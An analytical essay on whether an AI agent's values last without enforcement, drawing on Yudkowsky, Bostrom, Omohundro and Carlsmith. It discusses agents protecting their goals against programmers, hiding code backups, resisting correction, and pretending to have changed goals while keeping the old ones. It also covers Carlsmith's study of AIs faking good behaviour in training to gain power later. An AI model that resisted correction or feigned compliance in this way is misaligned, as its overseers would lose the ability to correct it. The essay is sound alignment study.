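# Whether an Advanced Agent's Values Persist Without Enforcement

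## The claim and its origin

AI alignment is the study of how to build artificial agents that pursue what their makers want. One of its older questions is whether an agent's values, if the makers got them right, would last on their own or would need someone to watch over them. People usually ask, more pointedly, what stops an AI from rewriting its goals if it can rewrite its own program and its goals are part of that program.

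*Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001) gives an early answer to the question of how to prevent a self-modifying AI from changing its goal system, the parts of an agent that represent its goals and turn them into choices. Yudkowsky wrote this near-book-length design study for the Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. He answers that you don't prevent it and don't need to, because a Friendly AI, meaning one that benefits people and does not harm them, could change its goal system but would not want to.

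An AI knows that its actions come from its goal system and tend to bring about whatever its goals describe. Adding hostile goals would therefore probably lead to hostile acts. An AI that cares about people considers those acts bad, so it also considers the edit bad and doesn't make it. Yudkowsky compares the AI to Gandhi, who could have become evil but didn't, because people would have been hurt and he cared about them.

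This can look circular, because the goals are used to justify themselves. He says it only amounts to demanding a reason before making a change, and an arbitrary change has none. He says the AI would of course make a justified change, as you or I would, and that his own philosophy changes and improves while remaining altruistic. So the 2001 claim allows a good deal of change and excludes only changes that are wrong by the present goals. He admits that whether anyone could know that an AI's evolving philosophy will stay friendly is a different question, and in a way the one the whole study is about.

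### The reluctant servant

People who ask what stops the AI often imagine a servant whose own desires are kept in check by a set of rules. The best-known rules are the Three Laws of Robotics from Isaac Asimov's science fiction. A robot may not injure a human being or, through inaction, allow one to come to harm. It must obey human orders unless they conflict with the first law. It must protect its own existence unless that conflicts with the other two. In a 1947 story, Asimov made the first law so basic to the robot's brain that removing it would leave the brain unstable.

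Yudkowsky calls this a pipe dream because thoughts make the decisions, and programmers cannot specify thoughts the way they specify code. He points out that no human language makes it at all difficult to form an unfriendly sentence. He also thinks such a rule would not survive the AI's own inspection. Suppose the programmers add code that makes the AI believe the sky is green and ignore contrary evidence. A young AI believes it, but once the AI can form beliefs about its own beliefs, it notices the anomaly and corrects it. A mature AI of the sort he has in mind would treat a line of code only as evidence that some programmer thought the line was a good idea.

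Yudkowsky argues that a law that conflicts with the rest of an AI's mind would not last, just as a false belief that the sky is green would not. To save the law, the programmers would need a second inhibition to protect the first, and more inhibitions to stop the AI whenever it tried a new line of thought. Every gain in intelligence would then be cause for alarm, a situation he calls the "Adversarial Swamp". If the AI wants to be friendly, he argues, each gain in intelligence instead makes its friendliness stronger.

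He thinks the servant picture comes easily because people read their own evolutionary history into machines. Our ancestors lived in groups where tribal politics strongly affected who ate and who mated, so selection favoured those who resented low status and tried to replace the chief when they saw a chance. He argues that this resentment is a complex trait that took millions of years to evolve and won't appear in source code on its own. Selfishness, he says, is also something evolution added to minds, so an AI without a goal system centred on itself has nothing to suppress. When people object that an AI will serve its own goals instead of humanity's, he asks where those other goals would come from.

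All this assumes that people design the AI. Yudkowsky did not plan to use evolution to build one, and he thought that breeding diverse populations of AIs would make friendliness substantially harder to achieve.

He accepts that an AI could go wrong and act in ways anyone would call hostile, and he treats programmer errors as nearly certain. But he objects that layers of restraint come into play too late: "If the AI stops wanting to be Friendly, you've already lost." He keeps safeguards in the design, provided the AI agrees to them. He expects it to agree because a friendly AI would have its own reasons to worry that stray radiation might flip a bit in its memory and turn it into something it would now regard as unfriendly.

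### Ends, means and utility

The claim concerns final goals, which an agent pursues for their own sake, and not instrumental goals, which it pursues as a means to something else. For example, you open the car door to get into the car, get in to drive to work, and drive to work to make money. Yudkowsky uses "supergoal" and "subgoal" for roughly this distinction.

Instrumental goals change all the time. In his worked example, an agent assigns a desirability of 23.75 to taking an action and 8.94 to not taking it, so the action is worth the difference, 14.81. An earlier event with an 83% chance of leading to the action is worth 83% of that, or 12.29. If one of the action's results becomes less desirable, lowering the desirability of taking the action to 19, the difference falls to 10.06 and the earlier event's worth falls to 8.35. Nobody has to edit the event's worth, because it is calculated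 from these other numbers. It would also fall if the agent learned that the event was less likely to lead to the action. An AI's instrumental goals may change every minute while its final goals never change.

Yudkowsky says that people asked him more often than anything else whether a means could take over from the end it serves. For example, an AI might value curiosity because it helps the AI to help people, and then come to value curiosity more than it values people. He compares this to pulling out the bottom block of a tower because you need one more for the top, when your only reason for wanting the block was to build the tower.

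His longer example is retaliation. Suppose an AI has learned that hitting back sometimes serves its goals by discouraging attackers. It could make hitting back a goal in its own right, so that it no longer had to work out the reasons each time. This would save perhaps 0.01% of the time the response takes, or perhaps 1%. But the altered AI would also hit back in situations where the present AI would expect only harm to its present goals. The present AI makes the decision, and it judges that the time saved doesn't justify the harm, so hitting back remains a means to its goals.

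Later writers mostly describe final goals with a utility function, an idea from economics and decision theory. A utility function U gives every possible outcome o a number, higher for outcomes the agent prefers. To weigh an action a, the agent multiplies the utility of each outcome by the probability of that outcome given the action, and adds up the results:

EU(a) = Σ P(o | a) × U(o)

The sum is the action's expected utility, and the agent takes the action with the highest sum. Self-modification is any act by which an agent changes its own program, including its goal system. In this framework, the agent scores self-modification like any other action, using its current utility function.

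### The pill

In a chapter on AI and global risk written around 2006, Yudkowsky used himself as the example instead of Gandhi. He wrote that he would not knowingly swallow a pill that made him enjoy committing murder, because he currently prefers that people not die. Even if the pill worked perfectly and he would be delighted with the result, that would not be a reason to take it, because he has to decide using the values he holds beforehand.

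Yudkowsky makes the same point with a stranger example in the 2001 study, where he imagines an AI foreseeing a future in which its goal system breaks down and gives it overwhelming satisfaction. The AI judges that future by how far it would achieve the goals the AI has now, and so considers it a disaster.

He offered the pill example in reply to people who think friendly AI is impossible because a powerful enough AI can rewrite its source code and break any constraint. He agrees that it can, but denies that being able to change one's motives gives one a motive to change them. He calls this mistake the Giant Cheesecake Fallacy, after the argument that superintelligent machines will build enormous cheesecakes because they will be able to.

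The philosopher Nick Bostrom had made much the same point in "Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence" (2003). He argued that a friend who tries to become someone who wants to hurt you is not your friend. More generally, if your top goal is X, and becoming a person who wants Y instead would make X less likely, it would not be rational to become that person. Decision theorists can make this precise under certain conditions.

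Both men qualify the claim. Yudkowsky would not *knowingly* take the pill. Bostrom expects a superintelligence with a friendly top goal to stay friendly, or at least not to get rid of its friendliness *deliberately*. The example therefore covers only an agent that sees the change coming and understands what it will do. It doesn't cover an agent changed without its knowledge, as the man would be if somebody slipped the pill into his coffee.

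Yudkowsky soon disavowed the 2001 study. He later told readers on his homepage to assume that anything he wrote in 2001 or earlier was by a different person with the same name. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) updated part of the theory with a new account of what a friendly AI should aim at. He kept his answer about rewriting goals after the disavowal, as the pill example from years later shows.

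He later attached stricter conditions to the claim. *What I Think, If Not Why* (Yudkowsky, 2008) describes two ways a self-improving AI might develop. In the default case, researchers with shallow insight build an AI that improves itself haphazardly. Its changes make it more capable but may also cause value drift, which is gradual change in an agent's values that nobody chose. Eventually it becomes clever enough to guarantee the effects of its own modifications, and its values are then frozen. In the case he hopes for, the AI never makes a change that could alter its values, and its techniques are strong enough to guarantee this through a billion successive modifications.

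Edge's undated profile *Eliezer S. Yudkowsky* lists among his main concerns a theory of agents that keep stable preferences while they rewrite their source code. This focus suggests he did not expect such stability to come automatically. In 2001 he had relied more on self-correction, holding that an AI that really wanted to be friendly would find and repair surface errors in itself. He seems to have kept the view that such an agent would not want to change its goals, but to have lost confidence that this alone would preserve them.

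### The claim as an argument

Yudkowsky and Bostrom mostly argue about motive. The larger claim, that the goals of a well-made agent last with nobody enforcing them, needs more than that. Set out in full, it runs like this:

1. An agent's final goals change only if something changes how the agent represents them, or how it interprets that representation.
2. The agent has no motive to change them.
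3. Its ordinary thinking does not change them by accident.
4. Faults, copying and redesign do not change them.
5. Outside forces that would change them are absent or too weak.

So the goals persist, and nobody has to enforce them.

The opening premise is that an agent's goals change only when something causes them to, not merely with age. For example, a thermostat that stores a target of 73 degrees can be altered in two ways. Someone can edit the number, or they can leave it alone and fit a thermometer that reads five degrees too low, so that the room settles at 78. Similarly, an AI might keep the exact wording of a goal about people's welfare while its notion of who counts as a person narrows. A goal also need not be represented in one place. Yudkowsky describes a program that turns on the heat at 72 degrees and the air conditioning at 74. It steers the room towards 73, though the number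 73 may appear nowhere in it.

The other four premises cover the possible sources of change. Premise 2 covers the agent's own choices, which the example of Gandhi and the pill illustrates.

Premise 3 covers changes in the agent's mind that the agent does not choose, as it learns facts, forms new concepts, reflects on what it is doing, and grows used to certain means. The worry that curiosity could crowd out friendliness concerns this premise. Yudkowsky answers that an instrumental goal that outlived its purpose would be a bug in the code, and that the AI could recognise it as one.

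Premise 4 covers failing hardware, programming errors, imperfect copies, and new versions of the agent that the agent designs. The 2001 study treats preserving the agent's values through all of this as a job for engineers. Yudkowsky writes that Friendliness should be strong enough to withstand flipped bits, changes that reach only part of the system, and any number of programming errors, because a value too fragile for that is probably too fragile to survive a change of cognitive architecture. He doubts, however, that any programming or training could give lasting structures to a system that is stupid enough when it starts improving itself.

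Premise 5 covers everyone and everything else, such as programmers who have changed their minds, thieves, rival AIs, and competition that favours agents with other values. His default scenario makes this premise easy to accept. A single AI improves itself to superintelligence, possibly within weeks or hours, and gains nearly absolute physical power, at least potentially, so hardly anyone could tamper with it. In a world of many agents of similar strength, the argument depends much more on this premise.

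A person can therefore accept everything Yudkowsky says about Gandhi and still reject the conclusion. The pill example concerns premise 2. An agent with no wish to change might still change because it misreads a concept, is copied badly or is altered by a determined intruder.

The argument also applies whether or not the goals are good. If it works for Gandhi, it works for an AI built with the wrong goals. The default case that Yudkowsky described in 2008 ends with an unfriendly AI whose values stay fixed forever.

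## Persistence, self-protection, repair and policing

People who call an agent's values stable may mean any of four things. The values may last because nothing acts to change them, which is inertia. The agent may prevent changes because its present goals give it a reason to, which is self-protection. Some process may detect and reverse departures from the original values, which is repair. Or an outside party may keep the values in place, which is policing. A programmer who checks an AI every week and resets it when its values have changed is policing it, even though checking and resetting is a kind of repair.

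An agent with the same values on Friday as on Monday might have kept them through inertia, self-protection, repair or policing. One way to find out is to remove an activity and see whether the values remain. Testing for policing means removing the programmer. Testing for repair means making a small change to the values and disabling whatever compares them with the original. Testing for self-protection means keeping the agent from knowing about changes to itself or having any say in them. If the values remain with all three activities removed, inertia is enough to preserve them.

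Whether an agent's values persist depends on what disturbs them, since almost anything lasts if left undisturbed. So a test has to specify how long it runs and what interference it includes. Interference here means any cause that would change the values if nothing countered it.

### An inscription, a thermostat, a pill and a sorting algorithm

A name carved in granite persists by inertia. Nobody guards it and the stone does nothing to preserve it, yet people can still read it a century later. Rain wears the letters down very slowly, and the stone never recovers what it loses. If the town sends someone to recut the letters every fifty years, it is policing the inscription, and stopping the visits would show how much they matter.

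A thermostat keeps a room at 73 degrees through repair, so the room cools if someone switches off the heater on a winter day. The setting of 73 persists through inertia, like the inscription, because nothing in the thermostat checks or defends it. If someone turns the dial to 60, the thermostat will keep the room at 60 just as reliably. A system can therefore pursue a goal persistently while only inertia keeps the goal itself in place.

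In Yudkowsky's example, a man protects himself by refusing a pill that would make him want to murder people. If he were forced to swallow it, his values would change. His refusal doesn't explain why his values persist when nobody is offering him a pill. Something else must keep them in his brain then, and the example doesn't include it.

Self-protection also defends only the values an agent has at the time, so it doesn't restore earlier ones. Suppose somebody slips the pill into the man's coffee and offers him an antidote the next morning. He now enjoys murder, and the antidote would lead to fewer murders, so he refuses it by the same reasoning that once made him refuse the pill. To get his old values back, he would need a record of them and a reason to prefer them.

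In the 2001 study, Yudkowsky illustrates repair with an AI that wants to become more intelligent and has a fast algorithm for sorting data. If someone swaps in a slower algorithm, the AI switches back as soon as it notices. If someone also deletes its memory of the fast one, it eventually works out the fastest algorithm it can and installs that. If someone deletes the sorting function, the AI writes a new one, unless the damage has crippled it. He concludes: "Perturb the design, and the design will swiftly return to the norm." The removal test here is to prevent the AI from noticing the change, in which case the slow algorithm stays.

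The AI doesn't need a saved copy, because it still has the goal that made fast sorting worth having. Yudkowsky concludes from this that, in general, any instrumental goal the AI could not produce for itself is unstable. The AI will discard a feature as dead code unless it can justify the feature under its current goals. This is almost the opposite of inertia, because in such a design an unjustified feature disappears even if nobody outside the AI wants it gone.

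He then says that final goals need the same resilience, which is harder to arrange. The AI rewrites a deleted sorting function because a higher goal requires it. A final goal has no higher goal, so it is unclear what would give the AI a reason to rewrite a final goal that was deleted.

A mature AI would treat its programmers' code only as evidence, so he has it judge each part of the goal system by the rest. He accepts that some circularity may be impossible to remove. The core that remains, the wish to be friendly, corrects errors elsewhere. If that core changed, the AI would correct everything else to fit the changed core. The core therefore has to last in some other way, through inertia, self-protection or outside help.

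### What the claim asserts and how people defend it

The claim that an agent's goals last unless something changes them is a claim about inertia. People usually defend it with the example of Gandhi refusing a pill that would make him want to kill, but that is a case of self-protection, because he acts to keep his values.

Yudkowsky sometimes argues for inertia directly. In his essay *Ghosts in the Machine*, he asks where an AI's decision to remove its constraints would come from. The decision would have to be an effect of earlier causes, starting with the code the programmers wrote. If nothing in that code leads to the decision, the AI won't make it. This argument doesn't require the AI to do anything.

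Arbital's *Consequentialist preferences are reflectively stable by default*, an entry in an online encyclopedia that covers AI alignment, moves from persistence to self-protection within a few lines. Preferences are reflectively stable if an agent that is free to modify itself would choose to keep them. The entry applies the pill argument to an AI that always takes the action it expects to produce the most paperclips. It then adds, as "another way of stating this", that such agents have reason to protect their utility function and to create only agents with similar ones.

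But the claim that an AI won't edit its own goals is different from the claim that it will defend them. If no edit looks attractive, the AI can keep its goals without doing anything. Defending them takes a lot of activity, such as hiding backups of its code, scanning itself for tampering and resisting its programmers. An AI could easily leave its goals unedited without defending them, for instance if it didn't know that anyone was planning to change it.

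The entry also distinguishes wanting stable preferences from having them. A less advanced agent may want to keep its preferences but not understand which changes to its code would preserve them. Such an agent needs either more skill at self-modification or enough caution not to modify itself. The cautious agent keeps its values passively, by leaving its code unchanged, but it gives up improvements.

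In 2001, Yudkowsky listed which assumptions AI designers could safely plan around and which they could not, and he put "mental inertia" among the unsafe ones. He considered it safe to assume that the AI understands its own goal system and can change it however it likes. A change to the goal system then lasts through rounds of self-improvement only if the AI's beliefs about its goal system include that change. So for a mature AI of this kind, his case for lasting values depends mostly on self-protection and repair.

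Why an AI's values persist matters when people want it to be corrigible, meaning willing to let its makers correct it, including its goals. If inertia keeps the values in place, the makers can remove the AI's resistance to being changed without making its values less stable. If the AI's self-protection kept them in place, removing that resistance removes the source of their stability, and the makers will have to supply repair or policing instead.

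### Whether self-protection is enforcement

Someone who thinks values need enforcement could reply that Gandhi polices himself. Yudkowsky would probably say that nobody is enforcing anything, since Gandhi just does what he wants. In *Ghosts in the Machine* he writes that the conscience the programmers build is the AI itself.

Much of this dispute is about what "enforcement" means. Both sides can agree that someone offers Gandhi the pill and that his values would change if he didn't refuse it. These facts don't settle which meaning to use. Gandhi is enforcing his values if enforcement is any activity without which they would be lost, but not if it means making an agent act against its wishes.

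There is also disagreement about when each arrangement fails, which no definition can settle. An outside inspector keeps working after the agent's values change, because the inspector's motives are separate from the agent's. An agent that protects its own values has no independent check. Once its values have changed, it defends the new ones, and more intelligence makes it better at this. Policing can fail too, since the inspector's values can change and a clever agent may evade inspection. But inspector and agent fail together only if there are two faults, or one that affects both, whereas a single unnoticed change can defeat self-protection.

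Yudkowsky proposed "wisdom tournaments" to check how much an AI depends on outside safeguards. Testers would take a version of the AI, shut down half its brain, give it false information, add bugs and moral biases, and switch off every safeguard. If it still made the right decisions, it could do without policing under those conditions. But the testers wouldn't know whether inertia was enough, because the AI might have been repairing itself throughout. To find out, they would also have to disable the repairs, which is awkward in his design because the AI's wish to be friendly also makes it fix its mistakes.

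### What happens when nothing acts

People who disagree about whether values need upkeep often disagree about the zero-force state, which is how something behaves when no force acts on it. A theory has to explain departures from the state it treats as zero-force, but not that state itself.

Aristotle thought that motion needs a continuing cause, because a cart stops when the ox stops pulling it. Newton held that a body keeps its speed and direction unless a force acts on it, and that friction stops the cart. Both accounts fit an ordinary cart on an ordinary road, but only Newton's accounts for the cart rolling further when you reduce the friction, and his laws let you calculate how much further.

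According to the inertia claim, values persist unless something changes them, as motion does in Newton's physics. The opposing view, closer to Aristotle's account of motion, is that values fade unless something upholds them, as New Year's resolutions seem to.

Biologists have had a similar argument. In 1908 the mathematician G. H. Hardy and the physician Wilhelm Weinberg independently showed that the proportions of gene variants stay the same indefinitely in a very large population that mates at random, with no selection, mutation or migration. Biologists call this Hardy–Weinberg equilibrium. Suppose 60% of the copies of a gene are variant A and 40% are variant B. In the next generation, 36% of individuals have two copies of A, 48% have one of each and 16% have two copies of B. A's share is 36% plus half of 48%, which is 60% again.

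The palaeobiologist Daniel McShea and the philosopher Robert Brandon proposed a different default in their 2010 book *Biology's First Law*. Under their "zero-force evolutionary law", which Matthen's review of the book gives in full, diversity and complexity tend to increase in the absence of constraint wherever there is variation and heredity. According to Shanahan's *Diversity and Complexity are Easy* (2011), they wanted the law to do for biology what Newton's first law did for physics. McShea adds on his web page *Complexity* that the tendency persists when selection and constraint are acting, although they can mask it.

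McShea, Wang and Brandon (2019), in *A quantitative formulation of biology's first law*, point out that diversity and complexity are both measures of variance, and variance tends to grow as random events accumulate. If two identical populations are separated and each changes at random, they will probably change in different ways.

Barrett, Clatterbuck and colleagues (2012), in *Puzzles for ZFEL, McShea and Brandon's zero force evolutionary law*, propose a rival law under which diversity and complexity do not change when there are no evolutionary causes. Some of this dispute seems to be about how to classify random mutation. If mutation counts as a cause, a population with no causes acting on it has no mutation and stays as it is, but if mutation is part of the background, a population left alone becomes more diverse. The two sides could still agree about what every actual population will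 do.

In real populations, variant A's share drifts. A population of 100 breeding individuals has 200 copies of the gene, and chance alone typically moves the share by about 3.5 percentage points in a generation, with nothing to bring it back to 60%.

### Whether an unselected goal stays put

*Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023), a long study of whether AIs might fake good behaviour in training in order to gain power later, considers a model that wants to make paperclips. The model works out that it should score as well as it can in training, so that its goal survives and it can make paperclips afterwards. Under the crystallization hypothesis, the model's goals then stop changing, because its goal already makes it aim for the highest score and training can only improve its skill at getting there.

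Carlsmith doubts this, partly because training may affect the goals after all. He imagines an altruist who stacks bricks in a desert for a million years, in return for billions of dollars to give away, while a machine adjusts his brain to make him stack better. Carlsmith thinks the altruist would probably come to love good brick-stacking and feel revulsion at bad brick-stacking. A person's skills and values draw on the same impulses and habits of attention, so the machine could hardly improve the skills without changing the values.

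Carlsmith credits Katja Grace with a further doubt, which applies even if nothing acts to change the goal. A model that wanted staples would play along in training for the same reason as one that wanted paperclips, and would score just as well. Training therefore doesn't select for paperclips over staples, and Carlsmith says the content of the goal seems free to "float around". He guesses that a model that expected this wouldn't play along, because it would be helping a future model that wants something else.

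If nothing selects for the content of a goal, one could conclude, following Newton, that the goal stays the same or, following McShea and Brandon, that it drifts. Which happens depends on whether training keeps making small changes that don't affect the score. Carlsmith mentions regularization as a possible source of such changes. Regularization is a common technique that pushes the model towards something besides a good score, usually smaller numbers inside the model.

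For values in general, I would ask whether small random changes are part of how the agent normally runs. If a program only ever reads its goal from a file, they aren't, and Hardy–Weinberg is the better comparison. If the agent's goals are spread through a network that keeps learning, such changes probably are part of how it runs, and you can't remove them without stopping the learning. McShea and Brandon's law then fits better, at least as a starting assumption.

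You could test this by making many identical copies of an agent, keeping them apart, giving them ordinary work and measuring their values from time to time. If the copies never differ, there is no noise, or something corrects it at once. If the variance among them grows in proportion to time, they are drifting randomly and nothing is pulling them back. If it grows and then levels off, something is limiting how far they drift. You would also need to compare them with the original, in case they all moved in the same direction. McShea and colleagues do something similar for evolution, using equations that split an actual history into the part random change would produce and a remainder due to selection and constraint.

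Aristotle's picture, in which values fade unless something upholds them, would need different evidence. Researchers could shield the agent increasingly well from every disturbance they can find. If its values last longer with each improvement, interference was changing them. If they fade at the same rate however good the shielding, they need something to uphold them.

### A toy model

A small calculation shows how much difference noise and repair make. Let x be how far one of the agent's values has moved from where it started, for example the weight it gives to other people's welfare. At each step:

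x(next) = (1 − k) × x + e

Here e is a random change with mean zero and standard deviation 0.01, and k is the fraction of the distance that repair recovers at each step.

Without noise, the inertia claim is correct, because e is always zero and so x stays at zero with or without repair.

With noise but no repair (k = 0), the variances of the independent steps add up, so the standard deviation after n steps is 0.01 × √n. After 10,000 steps it is 1.0, a hundred times that of a single step, and it keeps growing.

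With a pull of 10%, each step keeps 90% of the existing distance. This multiplies the variance by 0.81, and the new noise adds 0.0001. The variance stops growing when V = 0.81V + 0.0001, so V is about 0.00053 and the standard deviation is about 0.023. Without the pull, the standard deviation would exceed 0.023 after six steps.

| Steps | No pull | 1% pull | 10% pull |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.010 |
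| 10 | 0.032 | 0.030 | 0.022 |
| 100 | 0.10 | 0.066 | 0.023 |
| 1,000 | 0.32 | 0.071 | 0.023 |
| 10,000 | 1.0 | 0.071 | 0.023 |

Even a 1% pull is enough to stop the growth, although in the first ten steps you would hardly notice it.

Repair has to pull the value towards the original, so something must keep an accurate record of the original. If the record takes random steps too, repair pulls the value towards a moving target, and the spread grows again. Engineers can keep digital records very accurate with error-correcting codes, but the agent still has to interpret the record.

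In this model, self-protection blocks some of the steps but doesn't reverse any that get through. Suppose an agent foresees and refuses 99 of every 100 steps. Out of 10,000 steps, 100 get through, and the standard deviation is 0.1. Blocking 99% of the steps makes the standard deviation only ten times smaller, because it grows with the square root of the number of steps. After a million steps, it still reaches 1.0.

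Drift is worse when the steps lean in one direction. If each step averages 0.001 towards selfishness and nothing pulls the agent back, it will have moved about 10 units that way after 10,000 steps, far more than the random part would move it. With a 10% pull, it settles about 0.01 from where it began.

Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Drift No More?*, applied a model of this kind to conversations with language models. They measured how far a language model's next-word probabilities were from those of a reference model, GPT-4.1. In one task, the model had to keep rewriting a passage as three formal bullet points while the user pushed increasingly for anecdotes and a chattier tone. To check whether the distance tended to shrink after turns when it was large, they fitted a line to the change in distance against the current distance. A random walk has a true slope of zero, and a 10% pull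 gives −0.1.

Their slopes without reminders were −0.957 for GPT-4.1, −1.049 for LLaMA-3.1-70B and −1.432 for LLaMA-3.1-8B. They read the negative slopes as evidence of a restoring force and conclude that drift levels off. I think the slopes are weaker evidence than they look. The slope would also be −1 if each turn's distance were unrelated to the last, in which case no drift would be accumulating and there would be nothing to restore. Even a random walk often gives a slope well below zero over only eight turns, the length of the task. With reminders, the slope for the 8B model was −2.444, which taken literally means that each deviation overshoots the resting point and ends up larger on the other side.

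Dongre and colleagues may still be right that drift in these conversations levels off, since the model can reread its original instructions at every turn and use them to correct the drift. But they measured how well models keep track of a task, which they distinguish from a change in values. An agent whose values are changing may have no instructions to reread.

The toy model treats a value as a single number that moves smoothly. Real values may not behave like this, since some small changes would have no effect and one flipped bit might have a large one. Still, the model gives a rough idea of how long inertia alone can preserve a value. Suppose we can tolerate a standard deviation of 0.1. An agent with no repair reaches that limit after 100 steps of 0.01. With steps of 0.000001, it would take ten billion.

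## An agent's reasons to keep its own goals

Gandhi's reason for refusing the murder pill carries over to any agent with a utility function. Suppose an agent has the utility function U and could replace it with a different one, V. The expected utility of the replacement is:

EU(switch to V) = Σ P(o | switch to V) × U(o)

Adopting new goals V affects this score only by changing how the agent would act, and therefore how likely each outcome is. The agent's current goals U still determine how good each outcome is. The agent switches only if switching scores higher than keeping U.

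An agent with utility function U often can't increase expected U by switching to another function, V. Suppose its later self would have the same options, knowledge and skill with either function, and nobody else reacts to which one it has. A later self with U would choose the option with the highest expected U. If it had V instead, it would choose the option with the highest expected V, whose expected U is at best equal. Switching makes no difference if both functions lead to the same choices.

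### From one agent to almost any agent

In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2008) uses this reasoning to predict how advanced AI of any design will behave. He describes several "drives", tendencies that an AI will have unless someone explicitly counteracts them, including one to preserve its own utility function. In *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of a ten-minute talk on the paper, Omohundro (2009) imagines an agent that loves books until a malicious arsonist gives it the goal of burning them. The agent would then actively work against its old goal, which is worse than neglecting it.

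He thinks this makes self-modification unusually sensitive. Although a faster algorithm improves everything an AI does afterward, a change that subtly alters its goals spoils all of it, as judged by its current goals. So he expects AIs to study themselves closely before changing their own code, and to write out their goals explicitly to make clear what later versions are supposed to serve.

Omohundro doubts that designers could avoid this by forbidding self-modification. He expects that an AI given a revulsion to changing its source code would build other agents to run the altered computations. Or it might add a new layer of software on top of the old one and make its changes there.

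The argument depends on the agent having a utility function, and Omohundro says AIs will come to behave as if they had one. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis will drive in circles, using up time and energy without ending up better off by their own standards. Competitors can take money from anyone with such preferences. A self-improving AI would look for such weaknesses in itself before anyone exploited them, and if it removed them all, it would maximize expected utility.

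Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, is less sure about the pressure to be consistent. He discusses beliefs that break the rules of probability, which a clever bookmaker can exploit with a set of bets. An agent that never expects to meet such a bookmaker, or doesn't bet, loses little by holding such beliefs, and correcting them takes effort. Much the same could be true of slightly inconsistent preferences. If so, some capable agents may never acquire the utility function that the argument assumes.

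Bostrom calls the preservation of final goals "goal-content integrity". An agent that keeps its present goals is more likely to act on them later, so it has a reason now to prevent changes to them. Bostrom classes goal-content integrity as a convergent instrumental value, meaning one that helps achieve a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations. He considers it more fundamental than survival for software, because a program that can copy itself has little reason to care about any particular copy. It could accept deletion if another program with the same goals carried on.

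### The price of a goal

Suppose an agent wants to make as many paperclips as possible. It expects to make 1,000 if it keeps this goal, but only 10 if it switches to wanting staples. It compares these outcomes using its current utility function, which counts paperclips, so it keeps the goal.

Now a stationery firm offers the agent 5,000 clips up front if it will then switch its goal to staples. Switching scores 5,010, so the agent accepts, using the same rule that made it refuse before. Keeping the goal was worth 990 clips to it, so it would accept any offer above that. It would want the firm to store the clips out of its reach, because after the switch it would turn them into staples.

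The number of clips needed to persuade the agent to switch goals also falls as it does its work. If the agent makes 20 clips a year for 50 years, and would make none after switching, its goal accounts for 1,000 clips at the start. By the start of the last year, only 20 clips still depend on it, so an offer of 21 would be enough.

An agent gives up nothing by refusing a bad offer, but it may have to give up a good deal to protect its goal from other people. Suppose there is a 1% chance that a hacker will change the goal to staples, and the agent can give up 50 clips for a guard who would certainly stop him. Without the guard, the agent expects 0.99 × 1,000 + 0.01 × 10 = 990.1 clips. With the guard it expects 950, so it goes without one. The agent still prefers to keep its goal, but it would rather accept a 1% chance of losing it than give up the 50 clips. In the other 99% of cases, the goal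 lasts because no one changes it.

The guard becomes worthwhile when the risk passes 50/990, or about 5%. It is also worthwhile at a 1% risk if the agent has more to lose. An agent that expects to make a million clips would lose almost 10,000 on average. The guard can also be worthwhile if the 1% risk recurs every year. Suppose the agent makes 20 clips a year for 50 years, and makes none once hacked. It then has only a 60.5% chance of finishing with its goal intact, and it expects to make about 782 clips instead of 1,000. That expected loss of about 218 clips is more than the 50 it would give up for a guard over the whole period.

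How hard an agent defends its goals depends on how ambitious they are, how long they will take to achieve, and how difficult they are to protect. Omohundro's example of a chess robot that breaks into other machines to copy itself fits an agent with a lot to gain and easy ways to gain it. An agent with modest goals and a short task may do best by not defending its goals at all.

### When an agent would change its goals

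The stationery firm reacts to the agent's goals, which violates one of the conditions under which an agent can't gain by switching goals. Most of the exceptions that Omohundro and Bostrom list violate the same condition.

Omohundro credits Carl Shulman with the most interesting exception, in which an agent benefits from changing its own goals. Suppose an agent cares only about paperclips and has 1,000 of them, and a thief is thinking of stealing 300. Chasing him afterwards would use up 50 clips and recover none, so the agent won't do it. If the thief can read the agent's code, he knows this and steals the clips. But if the agent first gives itself a final goal of punishing thieves, and lets him see it, he stays away and the agent keeps 1,000 clips instead of 700.

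In 2001, Yudkowsky described an AI that declined to make retaliation a goal in its own right, but the only benefit he counted from adopting such a goal was saving a little thinking time. The benefit is much larger when other people can see the goal and respond to it.

Bostrom calls the cooperative version social signalling. An agent may miss out on good deals because potential partners don't trust it to keep its side. It could then adopt honouring its commitments as a final goal and let the partners verify that it has. He adds that others may have preferences about what the agent wants, and the agent may change its goals to please or annoy them.

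*Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), a later post on Omohundro's website, extends this to agents in trouble. It describes a system so poor that it accepts payment to promote a marketer's products, and defeated military systems that would rather have some of their goals altered than be destroyed. In the paperclip case, an agent about to be scrapped expects to make no more clips. If it can save itself by becoming a staple-maker that also makes 10 clips, it switches.

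In these cases, if the thief, the partner or the owner can't inspect the agent's code, the agent does better by pretending to have changed while keeping its old goals. So the easier an agent's goals are to read, the more reason it may have to actually change them.

*An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (2020) extends the strategic exception into a challenge to the orthogonality thesis, Bostrom's claim that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. The paper argues that the changes an AI wants to make to its utility function for strategic reasons would probably depend on how intelligent it is. It adds that many kinds of AI might end up with similar components in their utility functions because they face similar strategic problems.

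Some agents have goals about their own goals. Omohundro gives the deliberately odd example of a utility function that counts the total future time during which the utility function stored inside the agent has the value zero. The agent can best maximize this total by replacing its stored function. Bostrom gives a more familiar example, an agent that wants to become motivated by compassion. He thinks something like this may happen when people decide to have a child. They may not much like children at the time, but they predict that they will come to value the child for its own sake.

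If part of a utility function covers situations that will almost never come up, an agent may also lose more by storing it than it gains. For example, suppose storing a clause about paperclips on Mars means making 2 fewer clips, and the clause has a 1 in 10,000 chance of making a difference of 1,000 clips. Keeping the clause gains only a tenth of a clip on average, so the agent deletes it.

Bostrom adds an exception for agents that follow evidential decision theory, which means choosing the action that would be the best news about how things will turn out. Such an agent might believe that many similar agents exist elsewhere and that its own choices are evidence about theirs. It might then adopt the goal of caring about those agents, because doing so would be evidence that they have started caring about it. But he points out that the agent could get the same result by acting as if it had that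 goal, without changing its goals.

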